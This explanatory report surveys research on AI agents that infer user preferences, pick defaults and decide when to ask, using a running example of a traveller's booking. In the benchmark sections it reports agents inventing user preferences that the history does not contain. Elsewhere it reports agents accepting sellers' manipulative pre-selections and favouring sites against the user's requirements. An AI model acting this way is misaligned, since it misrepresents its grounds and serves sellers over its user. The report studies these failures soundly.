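Several tests published in 2026 hide a user's preferences in a simulated history and then set tasks that depend on them. In *ADAPTARENA*, Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026) wrote 480 tasks for a shop, a discussion forum and a map site. They invented ten users with twelve preferences each, such as driving rather than cycling, and had a language model act out one browsing session per preference. A later task might be to find out how long a journey takes, and the agent can give a definite answer only if it works out how the user likes to travel.

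Two annotators who looked at recordings of the sessions identified the preference in 85.83% of cases on average. When GPT-5 reconstructed each user's profile from the sessions, the result covered only 51.67% of the true profile, even though its material included the reasoning of the model that acted out the sessions, and that model's instructions stated the preferences. The comparison is rough, because the annotators identified preferences from individual sessions while GPT-5 had to produce a whole profile.

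Shin and colleagues then tested agents without that advantage. Their system retrieved the two past sessions most relevant to the task, inferred a preference from them and passed it to the agent. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of six models, succeeded in 15.62% of tasks, compared with 7.71% without history and 82.92% when the researchers supplied the relevant preference. When they swapped in the history of a user with opposing preferences, its success rate fell to 7.50%, so the improvement came from the user's own history.

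The system retrieved the right session 71.88% of the time, but the agents acted in line with the preference in only 22.50% to 29.79% of tasks. A common mistake was to sort products, for example by price, when the user's habit was to filter them. Even when Gemini 3 Pro acted on the right preference, it finished the task less than half the time. Its success rate was 22.92% on tasks that depended on one preference and 8.33% on tasks that depended on two.

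*PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more evidence of each preference, showing it in five to eight separate browsing sessions. An agent produced these sessions by browsing real websites as each of 100 simulated users. The test has 2,524 requests, some about preferences ("Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy") and others about a particular page the user visited before. The researchers' own memory system stores records of individual sessions and a summary of recurring habits. With this system, the best success rate on preference requests was 62.73% for tasks on one website and 26.37% for tasks across two or three. Removing the summary of habits lowered Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 45.27% to 37.52% over both kinds of task. Success also fell as the number of past sessions grew, because the agent had more irrelevant material to search.

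The evidence is more scattered in *Persona2Web* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026), where each of 50 simulated users has about 2,000 history entries spread over a year, and only 3.56% of entries state a preference explicitly. In one task, the user asks for doctors in "my usual area" who match "my preferred provider gender", and the agent must also infer which website to use. Agents never succeeded without the history, and the best success rate with it was 13%.

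| Test | How the history shows a preference | No history | Best with history | Best when told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptArena | One session | 9.17% | 15.62% | 82.92% |
| PersonaTrail, one website | Five to eight sessions | 1.96% | 62.73% | – |
| PersonaTrail, several websites | Five to eight sessions | 0.20% | 26.37% | – |
| Persona2Web | Traces over a year | 0% | 13% | 27% |

A low success rate isn't a direct measure of bad inference, for the reasons given in the last column. In Persona2Web, an agent given the user's whole profile in writing still failed nearly three-quarters of the time, often because it couldn't operate the website. When Kim and colleagues repeated the GPT-4.1 runs about three months later, the model's success rate fell from 13% to about 2%, while its scores for finding and applying the user's preferences rose slightly. Most of the models in these tests are older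 or smaller than Claude Opus 5, which got about three-quarters of the inferable choices right in the iPhone test.

The tests are easier than Ana's request in two ways, though. They use phrases like "I usually enjoy" and "my preferred", which signal that there is a habit to look up, whereas "Book my trip" doesn't mention the seat. PersonaTrail also gives each user a single, stable preference on each topic, so an agent could do well on it without being able to handle Ana's switch from aisle to window.

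*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of the same weakness in a product-search test built from action logs. Models handled explicit searches well but struggled with the vague ones people start with, mainly because they made poor use of the user's history.

### Borrowing from other people

When a user's own record is thin, an agent can look at what other people chose. The uniform prior in the seat calculation assumed nothing about travellers in general. Suppose the agent instead knows that 60% of passengers on such flights choose the aisle, and gives this as much weight as ten flights by Ana herself. The 0.7 rule then gives

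$$\frac{1.05+6}{1.05+2.19+10} \approx 0.53,$$

and the agent books the aisle. Other people's choices have outweighed her three most recent ones.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* measures how much agents gain from sharing memory between users. The agents could share know-how (how to carry out a task and which preferences to look up) and the preferences themselves. On the VitaBench 2.0 tasks, Qwen 3.6-27B succeeded 7.0% of the time with no memory and 26.9% with its own user's preferences. Adding know-how from that user and others raised this to 29.1%, but then adding other users' preferences lowered it to 25.9%. The other three models also did slightly worse with other users' preferences, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

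Labels didn't fully prevent mix-ups. The prompt marked each borrowed preference as someone else's and told the agent not to copy its exact value into an action. An audit of 6,809 failed tasks in which the agent had seen such preferences still found 235 (3.5%) where it had used another user's value against its own user's requirements. The share is small, but each error could result in a booking based on someone else's preferences. Knowledge of which questions matter seems to transfer best. For example, Ana's agent could learn from other travellers' bookings that an airline's cheapest fare excludes a cabin bag, and would then need to find out whether Ana is bringing one.

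Borrowing becomes stereotyping when the agent selects "similar" people by a trait such as name, dialect, age or nationality and assumes the user shares the group's average preference. The line isn't always obvious. Xu and colleagues include demographic attributes in the historical data that gives an agent its starting picture of a user. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a survey finding that 50-year-old pantry owners regret eating Doritos and 18-year-old athletes mostly don't would provide a useful rule for other owners. Such a rule might well improve the average guess. But an agent that took Ana's informal English as a sign of a small budget might show her only hostels, and she would have no way of knowing it had left out the hotels.

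A system can also learn group bias from users' behaviour, even if no one gives it a rule about groups. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook's News Feed, which ranks posts by predicting what a user will engage with. In the United States, it ranked posts by friends of the user's own race above posts by friends of the other race, for both white and Black users. A second audit, in India, found that it ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how interested users were in the posts, yet when asked directly, users valued both groups' posts about equally. The algorithm had learned from quick, automatic clicks and reproduced a bias that people didn't endorse on reflection.

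That audit examined a feed, not an agent filling in a form, so it shows how the error could arise but not how often booking agents make it. Researchers could measure this directly by giving an agent the same request and history under different names and comparing the bookings. None of the three web-agent tests above makes that comparison, and two of them might reward stereotyping. In Persona2Web, a language model invented each user's preferences to fit their demographic details, and in PersonaTrail, a model chose websites to suit each persona. A stereotyped guess would probably be right more often about these users than about real people.

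Kim and colleagues observed agents inventing preferences. One agent filtered products to "4 stars and up" as if this came from the user's history, which contained no such preference. Such errors were common with ratings and prices, where the models fell back on the generally reasonable assumption that shoppers want higher ratings or lower prices.

### The case for guessing and the case against

The main argument for inference is that it spares the user needless questions. In Ning and colleagues' test, agents asked fewer of these as they saw more history. Kim and colleagues add that an agent can't assume its user is available at every step. They went as far as counting it as a failure when one of the two agent programs they tested responded to the missing history by asking the user and stopping.

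Users' answers aren't perfect evidence of their preferences either. Ana might say out of habit that she prefers the aisle, even though she has paid for a window seat three times in a row. In that case, her recent behaviour could be the better guide.

One argument against inferring preferences is that an agent may guess wrong and then count its own guess as evidence. Suppose the agent follows the 0.7 rule, books Ana a window seat on her next three flights without telling her, and adds those seats to her history. The estimated probability that she prefers the aisle falls from 0.39 to 0.26, although she hasn't chosen anything. The smart pantry made the same mistake when it treated the bigger bags it had ordered as a sign of a bigger appetite. To avoid this, Ana's agent should record who chose each seat and leave its own unconfirmed choices out of the count. Another argument is that some gaps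 aren't for the agent to fill, such as the reason for Ana's step-free request, which she chose not to give.

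## Choosing a default when nothing is known

Ana's booking must specify checked luggage, fare type and flight times, but her record has no information about her preferences for them. If neither she nor her agent chooses, each will be set to a default that somebody else may have picked for their own reasons.

### Where defaults come from

Ana may have set a rule herself, such as "take the refundable fare if it costs less than €50 extra". Such a rule serves her own interests as long as it still fits. If she made it for holidays she pays for, it may be a poor fit for a conference trip her employer pays for.

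A seller's pre-selected options may serve the customer or the seller. "One adult, economy" saves most customers a few clicks. Pre-ticked travel insurance earns the seller money from people who didn't want it. Both look the same to an agent filling in the form, and it can accept either without telling the user.

The agent's developer may add their own default, such as "choose the cheapest option that meets the request". Developers want satisfied users, but they also want tasks to finish without interruptions, and some may earn commission on what the agent buys.

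Finally, the language model has tendencies from its training, such as favouring the first product on a page. Nobody chose these tendencies on the user's behalf, and sellers can learn to exploit them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to a shopping agent. A quarter of the rewrites produced significant gains, while most made no clear difference. Across all the products, the average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points of market share, depending on the shopping agent's model.

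### Why people keep the default

The best-known evidence that people tend to keep defaults comes from organ donation. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. When people had to sign up, 42% agreed. When they were donors unless they objected, 82% stayed donors. When they had to choose without a default, 79% agreed, so most of those who didn't sign up in the first version were probably not opposed to donating.

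Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. Making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, which researchers usually consider a medium to large effect. The results varied widely, with defaults working better in consumer choices than in environmental ones. Defaults also worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as something they already had.

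Later work gives reasons to doubt the size of the effect and its consequences. Whether a transplant happens depends on relatives and hospitals as well as on the donor's agreement. Arshad, Anderson and Sharif (2019) compared 35 countries and found no significant difference in deceased donation between opt-in and opt-out countries. Maier and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a larger collection of studies on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented. When they allowed for unpublished null results, the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. The evidence was inconclusive for the group of nudges that includes defaults. The figure of 0.68 is therefore probably too high for a typical default, though some defaults clearly have large effects.

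### Agents keep defaults too

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents accept a pre-selected option when the user has expressed no preferences. The researchers ran 3,600 agents on six models in a mock online grocery, where each agent chose between two products in six categories, such as tomatoes and coffee. They varied which product the shop pre-selected, so an agent that ignored the pre-selection would end up with the pre-selected product half the time.

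The agents kept the pre-selected product about 92% of the time with reasoning switched off and 86% of the time with high reasoning effort. The shop's steering influenced them more than it influenced people in the experiment the researchers had modelled theirs on. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) reports a similar gap between models and people in a different decision task.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash went from keeping the default 84% of the time to 48%, roughly the rate expected by chance, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 100%. Reasoning had the opposite effect on another kind of steering. When the shop labelled a product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category, the share of agents choosing it rose from 96% without reasoning to 98% with it. Unlike the pre-selection, that label contains some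 information about the product.

Keeping the shop's default choice of tomatoes does no harm to a user who doesn't care which tomatoes they get, but other defaults cost the user money. For *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) inserted manipulative designs, including pre-selected options that benefited the seller, into 55 real consumer websites. Both the 29 people and the five agents they tested avoided the pre-selected options less than half the time. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 16 kinds of manipulative design and found that the agents often put finishing the task first, even when they mentioned the manipulation in their reasoning.

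The sentence next to a default can matter as much as the default itself. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, gave seven models two games about shared resources, with a number already filled in as the model's move. They measured the pull of a default value $d$ as

$$P(d \mid d \text{ is pre-filled}) - P(d \mid \text{nothing is pre-filled}).$$

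In a game about how many tokens to take from a common pool, all six default values tested pulled answers toward them on average, including 26, which no sensible strategy recommends. Inviting the model to "select whatever number you prefer" weakened the pull, and a trivial rewording could make a model that had followed the default nearly ignore it. These were single answers with reasoning turned off, in games unlike a booking. Still, a developer who finds that an agent resists the defaults on one airline's site has little reason to assume it will resist them on another's.

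### What a model picks when nothing is pre-selected

When a page has no pre-selected option, its layout can influence what an agent chooses. Allouah and colleagues told shopping agents that the user had not specified particular requirements and asked them to buy one of eight products in a grid of two rows. They randomised the products' positions so that differences between products couldn't explain a preference for a position. All three models favoured the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made the agent about five times as likely to buy it. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose products towards the right.

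Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effect persisted when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. Models also favoured particular products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time, and some brands of stapler never sold. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a user's default can change overnight without the user, the seller or the agent's developer deciding to change it.

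*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures how much more a user could pay because of such effects. The experiment shows a model two matched products, adds a sales message to one, and raises that product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. For GPT-4o, calling a pair of headphones a best-seller "chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a price about 13% higher. "Recommended by audio experts" offset about 20%, and "Only a few left in stock" less than 2%.

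GPT-4o chose the first-listed product in 56.3% of these trials, and in about 65% when it had little other basis for choosing. For models that respond normally to prices, though, being listed first offset a price increase of at most 3.2%. For two of the three models in Allouah and colleagues' experiment, moving up a row offset roughly a doubling of the price. The results probably differ because the two products in Buecheler and colleagues' position test differed only in price, which made the cheaper one an easy choice, while the eight products in Allouah and colleagues' experiment differed in many ways. Ana's choice of hotel looks more like the second case. Order can also matter when agents deal with other agents. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a study in which answering first gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality.

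Models also have default preferences. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave four agents tasks on copies of shopping and travel sites, sometimes stating a value such as frugality or tradition. When no value was stated, the agents tended to choose low prices and high ratings. All the milk and headphones they bought were among the cheapest 40% on offer, though the pattern was weaker for shoes. Guessing that an unknown user wants to save money is reasonable, but it can also lead an agent to book the 14-hour flight.

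Even when Gebreegziabher and colleagues told the agents to be frugal, they consistently chose the first headphones with a discount badge, although comparable headphones without a badge cost less. Most of the agents also took about half as many steps before buying when the page had promotional badges.

### Favourite sources

An agent may also favour one website over another. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on real web searches for products, accommodation and academic papers. It paired results from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated the list so that each result appeared in every position. All twelve models favoured certain sites in all three areas, mostly the same ones. For example, ten preferred Booking.com and half avoided Expedia.

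These preferences were strong enough to override the user's request. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent chose exactly one of them. If both came from sites the model felt neutral about, the worse result won 19% of the time. If the worse one came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, it won 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, it won 2% of the time. (All three figures are medians across models and areas.)

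Some of this may be sensible, because a site's reputation is evidence about refunds and reliability, which search results seldom mention. But the researchers also swapped the site names on otherwise unchanged results, and models generally chose the same product or hotel more often when it carried a favoured name. The researchers also created such a preference from nothing by training three small models to pick the better of two products, with an invented shop's name on the better one 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop's product in 70% to 75% of pairs where both products were equally good.

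Models favour certain shops more strongly when information is missing. Some requests specified a price that the search results didn't show, and models justified choosing a favoured shop by reasoning that it usually offers low prices. In a test with five models, they chose the favoured shop in 68.8% to 96.4% of evenly matched pairs. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both products, that share fell by 2.8 to 28.3 percentage points. Telling the models that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices barely reduced the bias. Ana's agent would therefore do better to look up each hotel's full price before comparing them than to rely on an instruction to be impartial, although for some models most of the bias would remain.

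Research agents fill gaps in a similar way. Wen and colleagues built a test, UNDERSPEC-DR, by removing details from research questions. When details were missing, the agents' searches drew less on the user's words and more on terms found neither in the question nor in anything the agents had read. One agent, asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy, answered the question. When the question no longer mentioned the tonsillectomy, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved.

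When Wen and colleagues removed all the important details at once, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, and the two specialised research agents did so in 2% or fewer. Runs in which an agent stated its assumptions often lost more quality than runs in which it noticed nothing. Agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious, so this doesn't mean that stating assumptions does harm. Removing preferences alone did less damage than removing the scope of the question or its technical terms. That may not hold for bookings, because a report can cover several readings of a question, but Ana can take only one flight.

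### Rules for choosing a default

The simplest rule is to choose what most people want. It works well when all mistakes cost about the same, as with a vegetarian's choice between two similar meals. When they don't, the agent should minimise the expected loss. Let $P(v)$ be the probability that the user needs option $v$, and let $L(d,v)$ be what it costs them to get the default $d$ instead. The best default is the $d$ that minimises

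$$\sum_v P(v)\,L(d,v).$$

The two rules can lead to different defaults, as with airline tickets. Suppose one traveller in five changes plans. A flexible ticket costs €40 more than a fixed one but can be changed at no extra cost. Changing a fixed ticket costs €250, including the higher fare on the new date.

| Ticket | Plans hold (80%) | Plans change (20%) | Average extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | €0 | €250 | €50 |
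| Flexible | €40 | €40 | €40 |

Four in five travellers would be better off with the fixed ticket, so it is the default under the first rule. But a fixed default has an expected cost of €50 per traveller, compared with €40 for a flexible one.

The answer depends on the one-in-five figure. The two tickets break even when the chance of a change is 40/250, or 16%. Conference dates rarely move, so Ana's chance might be only 10%. The fixed ticket's expected loss would then be €25, making it the better default. Someone who would struggle to find €250 at short notice might reasonably pay for flexibility anyway. Either way, the agent needs Ana's permission to spend the extra €40.

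Step-free access is an easier case. Most travellers don't need it, but a hotel with a lift and a level entrance suits those who do and usually makes little difference to the others. If such a hotel is available at a similar price, Ana's agent can choose it without finding out whether she needs step-free access this time.

If the agent has no idea of the probabilities, it can choose the option that is easiest to reverse. Ana can usually add a checked bag after booking, though perhaps at a higher price, but it may be harder to get a refund for one she doesn't need. A hotel room with free cancellation leaves her more options than a prepaid one. However, reversible options can cost more, and they are of little use if Ana finds out about the choice too late to undo it.

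The remaining option is to have no default and wait for the user to choose. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll and colleagues (2009) studied an American company that had required new employees to say, within about a month, whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. The company later switched to a standard scheme that left employees out unless they signed up. Three months after being hired, employees who had been required to choose were 28 percentage points more likely to have joined than those hired under the later scheme. In the paper's model, requiring a choice works best when people want very different things, as they do with hotel budgets like Ana's, and tend to put decisions off.

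In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, Ayres and Gertner (1989) proposed the *penalty default*, a rule that at least one party would not want, which gives that party a reason to say what it wants instead. In American sales law, a court can fill in a reasonable price if a contract leaves it out, but it generally won't enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity. The buyer and seller can state the quantity far more easily than a court could work it out later, so the rule pushes them to do so. The equivalent for Ana would be an agent that books no hotel until she gives it a budget. This would be harsh if she were on a plane while the rooms were selling out, so a penalty default suits information she can supply easily and in good time.

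An agent could also apply penalty defaults to sellers. If a listing omits the price or the cleaning fee, the agent could assume the highest plausible figure instead of assuming that a favourite site is cheap. Sellers with low prices would then have a reason to publish them.

Sunstein (2013), in *Deciding by Default*, discusses *personalised defaults* as a middle way between one default for everyone and making each person choose. These defaults are based on a person's past choices or on what is known about similar people, so they can suit a varied group without asking anyone. Sunstein cautions that they require personal data and can narrow people's horizons by repeating their past choices. An agent must also make an inference to personalise a default, so it can do this only when it has some evidence.

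### Pre-ticked extras in EU law

EU law already restricts defaults that add charges to a purchase. Under Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive, a trader needs the consumer's express consent to any payment on top of the price of the main purchase. If the trader infers consent from a default that the consumer had to reject, such as a pre-ticked box for insurance, the consumer can claim the money back. Most of the directive doesn't apply to passenger transport, but this article does. A separate EU regulation on air services allows airlines to sell optional extras only to customers who opt in. In a 2012 case about the booking site ebookers.com, the EU's Court of Justice applied that requirement to travel insurance sold by a separate company during a flight booking.

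The directive dates from 2011, and its drafters had human customers in mind. How well the rule fits an agent depends on who selected the extra:

- **The website ticked the box and the agent left it ticked.** Article 22 seems to apply as usual. The seller has inferred consent from its own default, and an agent that overlooks the box gives no more express consent than a person who overlooks it.
- **The box was empty and Ana's agent ticked it.** Here the rule fits poorly. The seller did what the law requires and received an active choice, perhaps without any way of knowing that Ana hadn't made it. Article 22 gives her a claim against the seller, not against the company behind her agent. Whether she can recover the money from that company would depend on its terms, on other law and on what she had authorised.
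- **The seller's own assistant ticked the box.** Ana's claim looks stronger, because the seller's software made the choice and the seller gets the money. If this counted as her express consent, a seller could avoid the ban simply by having an assistant tick the boxes.

These readings are based on the article's wording and purpose, and a court could disagree, especially about the second case. A developer can avoid the uncertainty by having the agent refuse every paid extra the user hasn't requested or approved, whether or not the box was already ticked. That rule would work badly if the airline sells flexibility as an add-on, because the agent would turn down the flexible ticket, which is the better default, unless Ana had approved the €40.

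## Deciding whether to ask, assume or wait

Ana's agent could ask her a question instead of relying on any of its guesses or defaults. It should ask when the *value of information* exceeds the *burden of asking*. The value of information is how much better the outcome would be, on average, if the agent knew the answer before acting. The burden of asking is the effort, delay and loss of privacy that the question imposes on Ana.

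### From confidence to consequences

Maes's learning agents used a simpler rule. An agent that sorted email, for example, recorded what its user did with each message. For each new message, it found the most similar earlier one, predicted the same action and gave the prediction a confidence level. If the confidence was above a "do-it" threshold, the agent acted. If it was only above a lower "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action and let the user decide. Course notes from the University of Waterloo describe the two thresholds as a way to adjust the agent's autonomy.

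Confidence alone is a poor guide to when an agent should ask, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. Suppose Ana's agent is 67% sure which seat she wants and 85% sure which day she wants to fly. The wrong seat would make a three-hour flight slightly less pleasant, while the wrong day could mean buying a new ticket for €160. It makes sense to ask about the day and guess the seat. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold can't do this, because any threshold high enough to trigger a question about the day also triggers one about the seat.

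In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived the thresholds from the consequences of each action. His example was LookOut, a program that read the email its user had just opened and estimated the probability $p$ that they wanted to schedule a meeting. The expected utility of acting is

$$p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, not wanted}),$$

and the expected utilities of asking and of doing nothing have the same form. The program picks whichever of the three is highest.

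The same calculation works for Ana's suitcase. Suppose an unnecessary checked bag costs her €35, adding a bag at the airport costs €25 more than adding it now, and a question costs her €2. If $p$ is the probability that she is bringing a suitcase, leaving the bag out has an expected cost of $25p$ and adding it has an expected cost of $35(1-p)$. The agent should leave the bag out if $p$ is below 8%, add it if $p$ is above about 94%, and ask in between. These two thresholds work like Maes's, but they follow from the costs and would be different for another choice.

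How sure a program should be before it acts depends on the user's circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is absorbed in something else, so the program should then be surer. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act with less certainty.

LookOut could also wait before offering help. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before opening the scheduling tool. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut adjusted its delay to the message's length.

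### The calculation for Ana's trip

Horvitz's version considers one possible goal. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a more general one to language models. Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability the agent gives to each possible set of preferences $\theta$, and let $U(\theta,a)$ be how good action $a$ would be for a user with those preferences. The best the agent can expect without asking is

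$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

If it asks question $q$ and receives answer $y$, its beliefs change to $b_y$. The value of the question is therefore

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b).$$

The agent subtracts a penalty for asking, $c$, from the value of each question it could ask. If the highest result is above zero, it asks that question and repeats the calculation with the answer; otherwise, it acts.

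When an answer would settle the matter completely, the value of the question is just the probability that the agent's guess is wrong multiplied by the loss if it is. With a cost of asking of €2 and some invented probabilities, Ana's choices look like this:

| Choice | Chance the guess is wrong | Loss if wrong | Gain from the answer | Gain minus €2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle or window, one flight | 1 in 3 | €3 | €1 | −€1 |
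| Short flight over the 14-hour one | 2% | €40 | €0.80 | −€1.20 |
| Day of the outbound flight | 15% | €160 | €24 | €22 |
| Hotel budget | 40% | €80 | €32 | €30 |

The agent should ask about the day and the budget and use its best guess for the other two. The €80 is the average cost of a wrong guess about the budget. Most wrong guesses would cost less than the €330 that the €200 room cost Ana in the earlier example.

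The one-in-three figure for the seat comes from weighting her ten flights equally, and other weights gave other probabilities. The choice of weights doesn't matter here because, with two options, the likelier one is wrong at most half the time, so her answer can't be worth more than €1.50 for a single flight.

Some answers only change the agent's estimate of a probability. In the earlier ticket example, changing a fixed ticket costs €250 and a flexible ticket costs €40 more. If Ana has a 10% chance of changing her plans, the fixed ticket is better because its expected extra cost is €25. Suppose the agent asks how firm her plans are. Four travellers in five say "firm" and have a 5% chance of a change, while the rest say "not very" and have a 30% chance. The agent would buy the fixed ticket after the first answer, at an expected cost of €12.50, and the flexible one after the second, at €40.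 The average is $0.8 \times 12.50 + 0.2 \times 40 = €18$. The question is therefore worth €7, the saving compared with not asking, and the agent should ask it.

If people who say "not very" had only a 15% chance of a change, below the 16% at which the two tickets break even, the agent would buy the fixed ticket whatever Ana said. Her answer would still reveal something about her plans, but asking wouldn't improve the choice of ticket.

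Dong and colleagues had a language model estimate the probabilities and simulate the answers to each question. In one test, the agent saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to pick which of three new flights the user would prefer. The other tests were online shopping, guessing an animal, and diagnosing a disease, where a correct diagnosis earned ten times the reward of a correct animal guess. Across 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand. Without the method, a developer whose agent books flights, restaurants and dentists would have to find a suitable confidence threshold for each.

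### When the user can correct a mistake

The calculation so far assumes that Ana is stuck with a wrong guess. She might instead notice that the hotel is too expensive and tell the agent to change it. If she catches half of the agent's errors and each correction costs her €5, the expected loss from guessing is

$$0.4 \times (0.5 \times 80 + 0.5 \times 5) = €17.$$

The gain from asking falls from €32 to €17, still well above the €2 cost of asking. Even if she caught every error, guessing would also cost $0.4 \times 5 = €2$. Acting first is better only if corrections are very reliable and cost less than €5.

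Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into a method called REVOIR. At each turn, the agent goes through four steps:

1. **Form a belief.** A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The scores become weights.
2. **Value acting now.** The agent drafts an action and scores it against each possible meaning, then takes the weighted average. If the user can reply, it also simulates the correction each kind of user would make, estimates how good its second attempt would be, and subtracts the cost of the correction.
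3. **Value asking first.** The agent drafts several questions. For each, it simulates the answers, updates its belief after each one, and values acting from there. It then averages the results and subtracts the cost of reading and answering the question.
4. **Compare.** It asks the best question if asking has the higher value, and acts otherwise.

Ana's hotel request might mean a budget of €60, €100 or €180 a night. The agent would work out which hotel it would book without asking, which it would book after each answer, and how much better off she would be on average if it asked.

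REVOIR looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop asking too early. Asking Ana whether her employer is paying might not change the booking by itself, but it could lead to a useful second question about the employer's limit. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list this short horizon as a limitation.

The tests of REVOIR used simulated cooking tasks, such as preparing an omelette for a user with hidden preferences like non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also satisfied about 6 percentage points more of the preferences than an agent that always asked. These results depended on examples of other users' preferences in the prompt. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as the agent that always asked, with one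 eleventh as many questions.

A second test used ambiguous factual questions, such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has several answers because there are several versions of the film. In one setting, the agent's first answer ended the conversation, while in the other the simulated user could correct it. With a small Llama model and a generous allowance for reading and writing, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation in the first setting. In the second, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and the quality of its answers hardly changed. The same model with ordinary prompting asked more questions when corrections were available, although it needed them less. With the smallest allowance, REVOIR also asked fewer questions in the second setting, but its questions and corrections together slightly outnumbered the questions it asked in the first.

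Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried two other versions of REVOIR. One chose questions to reduce its uncertainty about the user, whether or not the answers would improve the result, and the other asked until it was certain enough. With GPT-5.4-mini, these versions needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the original to produce answers of similar quality.

More reasoning did not make ordinary agents better at deciding when to ask. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions above low reasoning effort, and other models showed similar trends. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to whichever question they assumed the user meant. Qwen3.8-27B's silent guesses in the iPhone test fit this pattern.

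The users in both tests were simulated. As a check, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read 89 of the conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied the user. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 conversations, but the simulated user had accepted seven of the 15 answers that people found unsatisfactory. These numbers are small, but anyone designing an agent that relies on corrections needs to know how often users let mistakes through.

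### Counting later trips

Ana will probably fly again, and she would not have to answer the seat question each time. If the answer is worth €1 per flight and she takes four flights, it is worth €4 in total. The question still costs only €2, so it is now worth asking.

An agent that considers only the current booking will never reach this conclusion. On each flight it compares €1 with €2 and decides not to ask, however many flights Ana takes. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* addresses this problem with a method called Active Preference Acquisition. It values a missing preference $m$ at step $t$ by its expected benefit over all the tasks still to come:

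$$W(m) = \sum_{k>t} g_k(m) - C(m).$$

Here $g_k(m)$ is the expected improvement in task $k$ from knowing $m$, and $C(m)$ is the one-time burden of asking, including the risk of disclosing something private. If every relevant task gains the same amount $g$, asking is worthwhile once the expected number of such tasks exceeds $C(m)/g$. For Ana's seat, this ratio is two, so the third flight makes asking worthwhile.

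To estimate the benefit, the agent takes three sample tasks of each type, such as flight bookings or restaurant reservations, and calculates how much better its choices would be if it knew the preference. It multiplies this by the number of such tasks it expects and subtracts the burden of asking. It then asks the questions with the highest value relative to their burden until it runs out of worthwhile ones or reaches a limit, and keeps the rest for later.

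The paper tests the method on ActiveWebPref, a simulation in which each user has 27 attributes, about half of them hidden from the agent at the start. The main comparison covers 180 users with ten tasks each. Each task is worth between 0 and 1, and net utility is the ten-task total minus penalties for asking and disclosure.

| Policy | Questions per user | Task utility | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
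| Never ask | 0 | 6.289 | 6.289 |
| Ask about everything | 13.5 | 7.263 | 4.918 |
| Ask what a language model thinks is most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.080 | 5.631 |
| Value each answer for the current task | 2.0 | 6.853 | 6.664 |
| Active Preference Acquisition | 3.7 | 7.109 | 6.755 |
| Oracle | 2.1 | 7.265 | 7.058 |

Asking about everything gave better results on the tasks than never asking, but the burden of the questions outweighed the improvement. Letting the language model decide whether to ask also did worse than never asking. The model asked about every hidden attribute that could not affect any task, such as a favourite colour.

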